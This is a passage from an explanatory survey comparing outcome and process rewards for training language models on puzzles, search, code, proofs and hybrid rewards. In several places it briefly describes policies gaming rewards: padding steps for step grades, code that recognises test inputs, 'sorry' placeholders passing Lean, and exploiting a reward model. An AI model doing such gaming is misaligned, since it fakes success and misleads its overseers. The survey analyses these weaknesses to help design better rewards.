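They tried six values of the process weight w from 0 to 1, each on two selections of training problems. With both selections, the pure outcome reward left the model worse at abduction than before training, and a process weight of 0.2 was enough to prevent this decline. Deduction improved most at 0.8. Induction and analogy improved at every weight, with no clear trend above 0.2.

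The way GRPO scales rewards may explain why so small a weight was enough. As with the mixtures that Palandye and colleagues tried, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the weight when every answer in a group is right. The size matters when some answers are wrong. These are the advantages in a group with two attempts of each kind:

| Attempt | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
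| Right answer, matching trace | +0.71 | +0.93 | +1.39 | +1.41 |
| Right answer, faulty trace | +0.71 | +0.46 | −0.46 | −0.71 |
| Wrong answer | −1.41 | −1.39 | −0.93 | −0.71 |

At 0.2, training still reinforces right answers with faulty traces, though less than sound ones. At 0.8, it discourages them.

However, the measure of success favours the process reward. Zhu and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if both the answer and the trace matched, which is what the process term rewards. A model that learned to skip a line and still name the missing event would score worse. The drop in abduction therefore shows that outcome training damaged the traces, the answers or both.

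Matching against the reference is at least fairer here than in mathematics, where a sound solution may use a different method. After each event, the story determines who owns the chess piece, who holds it and whether it is broken, so a sound solution can differ little from the reference.

Zhu and colleagues trained each setting only once and warn against relying on differences of a few points. In another experiment, sampling eight attempts per puzzle instead of six sharply lowered deduction scores on one of the two selections. The peak at 0.8 could therefore be due to chance. The harm to abduction is more credible because it appeared with both selections. Abduction was still harder than deduction with the process reward. With w at 0.8, the model solved 23.5 percent of abduction problems and 55.9 percent of deduction problems. A model ten times larger solved 33.5 and 65.5 percent.

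### Search

A search agent answers a question by writing queries, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rewarded such agents only for their final answers, giving 1 for an exact match with the expected text and 0 otherwise. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.1 percent on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 27.6 percent after similar training without a search engine. The model also learned to search more often, although the reward did not depend directly on its searches.

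Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, argue that grading the steps works better. Their system, ReasonRAG, grades three kinds of step: writing a query, extracting evidence from the passages and writing an answer. In principle, the grade comes from sampled continuations, like Math-Shepherd's soft labels:

grade = average over the k continuations of v · αˢ

Here v measures how closely the final answer overlaps with the correct one, and s is the number of steps in the attempt. The factor α is at most 1, and a value below 1 lowers the reward with each extra step. If α is 0.9, the reward for a correct answer is 0.73 after three steps and 0.59 after five.

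Finishing every attempt would have taken too much computation, so a language model that could see the correct answer scored the unfinished ones. One question was whether the director of *Il Coraggio* or of *Shark Monroe* died later. An attempt that had so far looked up only the first director got 15 points, while a complete, correct attempt that began with the same query got 88. An attempt that named the wrong directors got 5. The scores therefore reflected both how much work remained and whether the steps were sound.

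GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the steps for the training data. Zhang and colleagues turned them into 13,289 pairs, each with a better and a worse next step from the same point. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better step more probable relative to the worse one and needs no new rollouts. On average, ReasonRAG answered 34.4 percent of questions correctly, compared with 32.8 percent for Search-R1, although ReasonRAG used about 5,000 training questions and Search-R1 about 90,000.

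| Benchmark | Search-R1 | ReasonRAG | Which system trained on questions from this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 39.7% | 41.5% | ReasonRAG |
| HotpotQA | 37.0% | 38.4% | Both |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 41.4% | 43.6% | ReasonRAG |
| Bamboogle | 32.0% | 36.0% | Neither |
| MuSiQue | 14.6% | 12.8% | Neither |

The last column matters because familiar questions are easier. On the two benchmarks that were new to both systems, each system won once, and the four-point lead on Bamboogle is only 5 of 125 questions. The systems also used different training algorithms, and only ReasonRAG learned from GPT-4o's attempts, so the comparison can't show how much the step grades contributed.

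Zhang and colleagues removed some of these differences by training their own model with Search-R1's method. It scored 22.0 percent before training, 21.3 percent with 5,000 training questions, and 32.0 percent with 10,000. Training on step pairs therefore produced a larger gain per question. Imitating GPT-4o does not alone explain this, because a model trained only to copy the preferred steps scored 23.9 percent. A cleaner test would apply DPO to GPT-4o's complete attempts, paired by whether their final answers were right, which would change the reward while keeping the data and algorithm the same.

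The result also depends on the version of Search-R1. Zhang and colleagues used the one trained from an instruction-tuned model. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the version trained from the base model averaged 38.0 percent on the same five benchmarks, well above ReasonRAG, though with a different retriever. Other training choices had even larger effects, far exceeding ReasonRAG's lead of 1.6 points. The base-model version's average on all seven benchmarks fell from 43.1 to 34.3 percent when training also updated the model on the text of retrieved passages, and to 35.0 percent with GRPO instead of PPO.

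Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They kept the models, data and algorithms the same and added a bonus of 0.1 when the agent answered wrongly but had retrieved a passage containing the right answer. The bonus should help most when every attempt at a question fails, since it separates the attempts that found useful evidence from the rest.

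| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval bonus | With retrieval bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 43.4% | 41.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 42.0% | 41.0% |

The bonus helped slightly in one case and hurt in three. Jin and colleagues conclude that the outcome reward already teaches the agent to write good queries. The check was also crude, because any passage that mentions *Il Coraggio* contains the right answer to the question about the two directors, even if it gives no date of death. The bonus also arrived at the end of the rollout, so it did not indicate which searches had succeeded. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this bonus but weaker evidence against grading searches in general.

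Rewarding the correct format worked much better for most of the base models. The agent has to mark its queries in a set way, or the search engine doesn't run. With partial credit for correct formatting, the average score of the 3-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO rose from 30.3 to 38.9 percent. Results were mixed for instruction-tuned models, which already follow formats well. Partial credit seems to have been most useful when the agent lacked a skill it needed.

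### Programming and tool use

A unit test runs a program on one input and compares its output with the expected output. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes two ways to turn a set of tests into a reward. The binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the share of tests the program passes.

The pass rate is more detailed than the binary reward, but it can favor the program that is further from correct. For example, a program that checks whether a number is prime might be tested on 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A program that always answers "not prime" passes four of the five tests and earns 0.8. Another program uses the right method, dividing the number by every whole number from 2 up to its square root, but stops one number too early. It calls all five numbers prime and earns 0.2, although changing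 a single character would fix it. The binary reward gives both programs 0.

Both rewards are outcome rewards, since each test runs the finished program. A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which line caused it, and a passed test gives no information about untested inputs. Tests do show which lines ran, and *ReCode* (2025) describes an earlier method, StepCoder, that uses this to exclude unexecuted code from the update. This improves credit assignment without judging whether any line is good.

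*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) trains a process reward model (PRM) to grade individual lines of code, using labels obtained by altering or rewriting parts of programs and checking the results with a compiler and tests. Its outcome reward model (ORM) learns from a teacher model's ranking of whole programs by quality. The two reward models differ in the source of their labels as well as the level of detail, so if the PRM performs better, the reason could simply be that running code gives better labels than a teacher model's rankings.

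Credit assignment is harder for agents that repair bugs in large software projects. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) notes that such an agent may take tens to hundreds of steps before the tests pass or fail. It trains a PRM that grades the steps against written criteria. *SWE-MILE* (2026) instead gets step grades from the tests. It copies the project after a step, runs the tests on the copy and credits the step with the change. In a simplified case with four steps, where 20 percent of the tests pass at the start, the credits would be:

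| Step | Tests that pass afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the file with the bug | 20% | 0 |
| Fixes the bug | 80% | +0.6 |
| Breaks a related function | 60% | −0.2 |
| Repairs that function | 100% | +0.4 |

A reward based only on the final tests would reinforce all four steps equally. Step credits identify the mistake, and an agent can't collect points by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same function, because the gains and losses cancel out. But the agent gets no credit for opening the right file, which it had to do to fix the bug. *SWE-MILE* therefore also measures how much of the relevant code the agent has explored.

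These step credits still measure progress towards passing the tests, so they miss any bug that the tests miss. An agent that wrote code to recognise the test inputs would earn credit for that step, just as it would earn a final reward for passing the tests under outcome-based training.

An advantage of software is that a trainer can copy it at any point, and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses such copies to assign credit to individual steps. It calls the resulting process rewards free. They require no labeling, but running an agent many times from the same point takes a lot of computation, as sampled continuations did in the mathematics trials.

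Many other agents work where copying is impossible. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that an agent can't take back an email or restore a deleted file, so a trainer can't go back and sample other continuations. They propose to read step grades from a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning, by comparing it with the model it started from:

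advantage of an action = β · log(probability after training / probability before training)

β is a constant that sets how strongly training held the model close to its starting point. If training raised the probability of an action from 0.2 to 0.6, the action gets 1.10β. If it lowered the probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the action gets −1.39β. Oh and colleagues prove that this ratio equals the true advantage if the trained model is optimal for an objective with such a constraint. In their tests, it chose between attempts better than reward models trained for the purpose. This suggests that outcome training can leave usable information about steps in the model. They used the grades to evaluate finished attempts, however, and not as rewards for further training.

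Tool calls are another source of step grades, since a program can check each one. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) gives a call 1 point only if the tool's name, every parameter and every data field match a reference exactly. This makes rewards frequent even when the agent rarely completes a task. It also fails any agent that reaches the same result in a different way, for example by checking a customer's order before the account when the reference checks the account first.

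*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives each turn its own reward. In the usual setup, one badly formatted tool call reduces the reward for the whole rollout to 0, even if the final answer is right, and GRPO then gives the well-formed calls the same advantage as the bad one. The paper's method assigns the credit for a correct answer to the last turn, so how much an earlier turn benefits depends on how far the algorithm passes rewards back.

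*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes three designs that studies often confuse: a reward for the final result only, a reward given at the end that adds intermediate scores to the final one, and a separate reward at every turn. The retrieval bonus of Jin and colleagues uses the second design. A trial that compares only the first and third changes both what the reward measures and when it is given, so it can't show which change caused a difference in results.

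*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on running the code whenever tests exist and using process rewards only as a supplement. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), finds that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at choosing between solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. Both judgements fit tasks with good tests, but are less helpful where the tests cover little of what the user wants or where an agent almost never passes them.

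### Proof

A proof problem already states the conclusion. Every attempt to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even ends with "so the sum is even", whether or not the argument works. A reward based only on the last line would therefore be the same for every attempt, and the policy would learn nothing from it. The reward has to depend on the reasoning, and the designer can give either one verdict on the whole proof or a grade for each step.

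A *proof checker* such as Lean can check both the individual steps and the finished proof, provided the proof is written in its formal language. Each step, called a *tactic*, changes what remains to be proved, and Lean rejects any step that breaks the rules of logic. When nothing remains, the proof is complete. A trainer can give 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else, and persuasive wording can't change the result. The trainer still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem. Lean also gives only a warning when the placeholder "sorry" stands in for a missing part of a proof, so the trainer has to reject proofs that contain it.

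Step grades from Lean are less informative than they seem. Consider an attempt to prove that a + b is even when a and b are odd:

| Step | Verdict | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| Write a as 2m + 1 | Accepted | 2m + 1 + b is even |
| Write b as 2n + 1 | Accepted | 2m + 1 + 2n + 1 is even |
| Propose m + n as half of the sum | Accepted | 2m + 1 + 2n + 1 = 2(m + n) |
| Finish by algebra | Rejected | The same equation |

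The mistake is in the third step, since half of the sum is m + n + 1. Lean accepts the step anyway because a proof may supply any number there, and rejects only the fourth step, where the algebra fails. A reward for accepted steps would therefore reinforce the mistake and penalise the sensible attempt to finish. It would also encourage padding, because a policy could swap a + b for b + a and back any number of times, and Lean would accept every swap.

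Lean can check exactly whether a proof step is legal, but judging whether the step helps means predicting how the rest of the proof will go, which requires sampled continuations or a learned grader. Counting the remaining goals is not a reliable substitute. A step that splits a problem into three easier cases raises the count from one to three, although it may be good progress.

Conversely, the verdict on the whole proof is reliable but rarely positive. As calculated earlier, if a policy gets 70 percent of steps right, a group of eight attempts at a 16-step task contains a success only 2.6 percent of the time.

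Dividing the proof into smaller results, or *lemmas*, helps because Lean can check each lemma's proof on its own. With four lemmas of four steps each, an attempt at one lemma succeeds 24 percent of the time. Eight attempts at each lemma take as many steps as eight attempts at the whole proof, and have a 62 percent chance of proving all four. Rewarding each proved lemma gives the model process-based reward for the whole proof, even though each lemma is judged only by its outcome. The model can't earn more of this reward by adding idle swaps, but someone has to choose lemmas that are true and that together prove the theorem.

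DeepSeekMath-V2 works with proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so it needs no formal translation but has to rely on a learned grader. The grader lists a proof's faults and scores the whole proof. Shao and colleagues noticed that a grader trained only to predict the right score could do so while listing faults that did not exist. They therefore trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real, and included its assessment in the grader's reward.

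This is a process reward for the grader because it depends on the grader's reasoning as well as its score. The policy that writes the proofs still gets one number per attempt, so its updates don't use the locations of the listed faults.

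## Combining the two rewards

Checking the final answer is hard to exploit but gives no credit for correct early steps in a failed attempt. Grading each step gives that credit, but a policy can learn to get high step grades without solving the problem. A *hybrid reward* uses both. Some hybrids add a separate judgement of the reasoning, while others only spread the final grade over the steps. Spreading the grade can speed up training, but it adds no new information about whether the reasoning is correct.

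### Weighted sums

The simplest hybrid adds the two rewards:

R = w · P + (1 − w) · A

A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, P is the share of steps that pass, and w is the process weight. Suppose one attempt at the cookie problem gets two steps right and then makes an error in the final division, so P is 2/3 and A is 0. For the attempt with the twelve-day week, P is 1/3 and A is 1.

| Process weight w | Slip in the last step, wrong answer | Twelve-day week, right answer |
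|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Above a weight of 0.75, the wrong answer earns more. Such a weight is defensible if the grader is reliable and the trainer mainly wants sound reasoning. But it also lets a wrong answer with plausible steps earn more than a right answer whose unusual method the grader rejects. With w below 0.5, every right answer earns more than every wrong one, provided that P can't exceed 1. This guarantee doesn't hold if step scores are summed without a cap, which is why a few empty steps could earn more than a correct answer in the padding experiments.

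A low process weight doesn't guarantee good results either. Palandye and colleagues' mixture with 10 percent process weight did worse than the pure outcome reward. *VeriGate* added the answer reward, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, to the PRM score of every step. Raising this weight brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy on GSM8K and AMC, a set of competition problems. Repeating the answer reward at every step may be part of the problem, because if the trainer adds up the rewards, a correct ten-step solution gets the bonus ten times. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer attempts.

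A weighted sum does add information about reasoning when P comes from a grader that judges its validity, because two right answers can then earn different rewards. However, the grader's errors then affect training on every problem.

### Gates

A gate lets step grades count only when the final answers meet some condition. In the gated reward of Zhu and colleagues, the trace's grade counts only if the answer is right. A wrong answer therefore can't earn reward for good-looking steps, but a group with no right answer still provides no training signal.

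*VeriGate* fills that gap. It uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers and turns to a PRM only when every answer is wrong. The advantage of step j in solution i is then

Aᵢ,ⱼ = (cᵢ,ⱼ − mean(c)) / std(c)

where cᵢ,ⱼ is the sum of the PRM scores from step j to the end of the solution. Suppose a group contains two wrong solutions:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
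| F: PRM score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| F: sum to the end | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| F: advantage | +1.71 | +0.35 | −1.01 |
| G: PRM score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| G: sum to the end | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| G: advantage | +0.65 | −0.70 | −1.01 |

An answer check would give all six steps an advantage of 0. Here training reinforces F's sound second step and discourages G's faulty one.

The paper proves that the advantages don't change if every sum c rises by the same amount or grows by the same factor. A policy therefore gains nothing from a style that inflates all the sums equally. But a style that adds 0.1 to every step score raises the first sum in a three-step solution by 0.3 and the last by 0.1, so the proof doesn't cover it. Because the method sums step scores, padding can also be rewarded when all the answers are wrong.

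In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on MATH. These are its average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | 24.8 | – |
| PRM scores multiplied into one number per solution | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| PRM scores credited step by step | 21.7 | 27.8 |

The gate made more difference than the step-by-step credit. Adding the gate moved both PRM rewards from below the answer check to above it, and step-by-step credit then added only 1.1 points. The full method gained 3.0 points over the answer check, and more than two thirds of that gain came from AMC. Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that corrects biases in the GRPO formula and uses no step grades, averaged 26.6 and beat *VeriGate* on MATH-500.

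The gain was 1.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter policy. The paper's abstract gives much larger figures, 20 and 12 percent, because it averages relative gains. Solving three AIME problems instead of two counts as a 50 percent improvement by that measure.

The gate opens most often on hard problems. Before training, the smaller policy failed every attempt on 46 percent of MATH problems and 83 percent of problems in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. The PRM is also less reliable on hard problems, and it gave low scores to many correct solutions from DAPO-MATH. Its scores were still useful on hard MATH problems. After a first round of training, the policy trained only on 2,969 problems that it still failed, and it averaged 24.7 with *VeriGate* and 14.9 with the answer check.

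*VeriGate* uses the PRM's scores for the reasoning only when no attempt in a group succeeded, so it does not address correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. If the solution with the twelve-day week is in a group with some wrong answers, it gets the same advantage as a sound solution.

### Potential-based shaping

*Shaping* means adding rewards that guide learning towards a goal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of shaping never changes which policy is best. The trainer gives each state s a *potential* Φ(s), such as an estimate of the chance of success, and each step from s to s′ earns

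F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For attempts that end, the potential must be zero at the end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Suppose γ is 1 and the estimate for the cookie problem starts at 0.5:

| Solution | Estimate before each step | Shaping rewards | Sum | Sum plus answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
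| Sound, right answer | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | +0.2, +0.2, −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Twelve-day week, right answer | 0.5, 0.7, 0.1 | +0.2, −0.6, −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A dozen taken as 10, wrong answer | 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 | +0.2, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Every estimate except the first is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is always the negative of the starting estimate. All attempts at the problem lose the same 0.5, so their ranking stays the same however wrong the estimates are. Padding an attempt with extra steps doesn't help either. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps in a loop can earn positive rewards, but going round the loop can't raise the total.

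The cancellation that makes shaping safe also limits the training signal it adds. If each step is credited with its own reward and all later ones, the sound second step earns 0.2 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.3, and the twelve-day week earns −0.6 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.3. The grader's lower score for the error cancels out in the sum. Each step's credit is just the answer reward minus the estimate before that step, which is how PPO uses a value model when λ is 1. GRPO with one total per rollout removes even the estimate, because subtracting the group average cancels the shared −0.5.

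Shaping therefore distinguishes the two steps only if the algorithm gives later rewards less weight. The −0.6 then counts for more, but so do misleading estimates. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) has an example of an agent crossing a grid that contains lava. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled so that it is −0.5 halfway there. Stepping into lava at that point ends the episode and raises the potential to 0, so the step earns 0.5, while a step towards the goal earns at most about 0.12. The shaping rewards over a whole episode have the same total whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, but an algorithm that mostly counts immediate rewards would learn to step into the lava.

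Language model training often departs from the conditions of the proof. *TACO* (2026) rewards a model for a tool call by comparing the correctness of trial answers given before and after the call. The paper uses the theorem to justify the form of the reward, not as a guarantee, partly because GRPO normalises the result. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the shaping rewards add up to a reward model's score for the finished response. That score differs between responses, so the sum is no longer constant, and a policy could gain by exploiting the reward model.

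### Rewards for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, also reward changes in the chance of success, but they measure them with a second policy, the *prover*. The credit for a step is

Q(step) + α · [prover's chance of success after the step − its chance before]

Q is the training policy's own chance of success after the step, and α sets the weight of the progress term.

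The prover has to differ from the policy. The policy gradient already reinforces steps that raise the policy's own chance of success, so adding the policy's own progress as a reward only makes the expected update larger, though it can still reduce noise. This fits the small gain that Singh and colleagues found with step rewards computed from the policy's own continuations.

A prover that is too strong or too weak gives little information. One way to build a stronger prover is to let the policy make K attempts and keep a correct one if there is any, which succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. Suppose the policy succeeds 20 percent of the time after a good step and 5 percent after a poor one:

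| Prover | Success after the good step | Success after the poor step | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| Best of 4 | 59% | 19% | 40 |
| Best of 32 | 99.9% | 81% | 19 |
| Best of 128 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

When Setlur and colleagues used progress scores to guide a search for solutions, a best-of-4 prover worked better than a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover. Their theorem supports a similar choice for training. The guaranteed improvement grows as the prover's scores vary more between the policy's possible steps, and shrinks if the prover and the policy disagree strongly about which steps are good.

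"Rewarding Progress" trained graders to predict how much each step changes the chance that a second model, the prover, will reach the correct answer. It added the graders' scores to the outcome reward when training Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Accuracy was more than 7 percent higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the iterations, not counting the rollouts needed to train the graders. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, so a prover can help train a model stronger than itself. The trained model also solved problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts.

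Progress rewards lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping because Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress. If they also credited each step with the progress made after it, the changes would add up to the final result minus a constant, and the same policy would be best under this reward as under the answer check. Crediting each step separately lets a useful step in a failed attempt earn a positive reward, but α has to be small enough that the policy doesn't learn to take steps that help only the prover.

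This method adds information about which steps help another solver, but not about which steps are valid. For example, any competent prover can finish the cookie problem from 96 cookies, whether the model reached that number by correctly taking a dozen as twelve or by wrongly assuming a twelve-day week. Setlur and colleagues argue that helpfulness is the right aim, since a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to find an answer.

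### Step rewards learned during training

PRIME, introduced by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, gets step rewards from final answers without sampling continuations. Its grader is a copy of the starting language model that keeps learning alongside the policy:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a verifier checks the answers.
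2. Each token earns β · log(grader's probability / starting model's probability), with β set to 0.05. A token that the grader considers twice as likely as the starting model does earns 0.035.
3. The trainer adds up these rewards over the solution, treats the total as a prediction of whether the answer is right, and corrects the grader if the prediction is poor.
4. The policy trains on the token rewards plus the answer reward.

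PRIME compares each reward with the average for the other three solutions. If only one of the four is right, its answer advantage is 1 and each wrong solution gets −0.33. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that PRIME does not divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify small differences between right answers the way GRPO does.

After 240 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 41.0 percent on seven benchmarks with PRIME and 38.1 percent with the answer reward alone. The paper prints the second average as 36.9, which doesn't match the seven scores it lists. The average gain was 3.3 points on the five mathematics benchmarks and 1.8 on the two programming benchmarks. The paper's 6.9 percent figure is for reward during training, not test accuracy. Each step took 28 percent longer with PRIME, but it needed only 40 percent as many steps to reach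 the same training reward, so it reached that reward about twice as fast.

Updating the grader was essential. A grader trained beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions and then left fixed became steadily less accurate as the policy changed. Even with updates, that grader did worse than one that began as a plain copy of the policy's initial model.

A further experiment casts doubt on whether step-level detail produced the gain. Cui and colleagues tested the grader as a source of rewards and as a value model, and it did much better as a source of rewards. By their formulas, the credit for a token differs between the two versions only by the grader's score for the whole solution, which is the same for every token. At least in this comparison, the advantage came from an up-to-date ORM rather than from finer credit assignment.

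An ORM can still add some information about reasoning, as Uesato and colleagues' ORM did in school arithmetic. But PRIME's grader would also learn to reward a shortcut that reliably produces right answers. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) found that adding step labels to the training of the underlying grader made no further difference. That test measured how well the grader chose solutions with right answers, so it could easily miss an improvement in detecting solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

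Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, an updated version of a paper called *Process Reward Learning*, use no grader at all. They start from the penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference model. An early token can lead the policy into text that the reference model would rarely write, so they charge that token for the later drift too:

Aᵢ,ₜ = GRPO advantage of solution i − β · sum of log(π / π_ref) from token t to the end

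Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give each token. These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is right:

| Model | No drift penalty | Usual penalty | Future drift included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

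The new penalty beat GRPO without a penalty at every size, but it did not always beat GRPO with the usual penalty. This measure also favours methods that keep a policy's answers varied, and it counts lucky answers as successes. The token-level term measures distance from the reference model, not whether a step is sound.

When Yao and colleagues subtracted the drift penalty from the reward before GRPO normalised it, training collapsed in all three models. GRPO in effect multiplies the answer reward by 1 / √(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate on the problem. The factor is 2 when half the attempts succeed and about 10 when one in a hundred does. GRPO also rescales anything added to the reward before normalisation, so a weight that suits one problem may be far too large for another. Adding the step term after normalisation avoids this.

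### Hybrids for tasks with many lucky answers

If right answers often come from wrong reasoning, the hybrid has to rank right answers reached by sound reasoning above those reached by flawed reasoning. Weighted sums can do this, as can gates that apply the process reward only when the answer is right. Shaping and *VeriGate* can't, and rewards learned from final answers do it only to the extent that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does.

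The result then depends on how many flawed solutions the grader catches. In the earlier example of a question with two options, 400 valid solutions and 300 lucky ones received the answer reward, so 57 percent of those rewarded were valid. Suppose a gate withholds the reward from every solution with a right answer in which the grader finds an error, and the grader never rejects a valid solution. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which detected 3.8 percent of such errors, would raise the valid share only to 58 percent. The best PRM that Zhang and colleagues tested, which detected 58 percent, would raise it to 76 percent. Combining the rewards therefore still requires a grader that can judge whether a solution is valid when its answer is right.

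### Changing the mixture

The best balance may also change as the policy learns. *VeriGate* automatically uses the PRM less as the policy solves more problems. On MATH, the share of problems that the smaller policy failed completely fell from 46 to 40 percent after one pass of ordinary GRPO. The paper suggests replacing the on-off gate with one that depends on estimated difficulty or the verifier's confidence. FAPO, the method of Ding and colleagues, tolerates right answers with flawed reasoning while most attempts fail, then discourages them later in training.

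None of the following experiments tests whether a mixture of rewards that adapts to the type of task beats a well-chosen fixed one. DeepSeek varied the reward by task for DeepSeek-V4, but it decided in advance which reward each task would get and did not report a comparison with a fixed mixture across all tasks. *VeriGate*'s experiments cover only mathematics. PRIME improved results in mathematics and programming using the same formula for both. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends a similar grader to agents by training it on pairs of attempts at the same task, and also uses one rule throughout.
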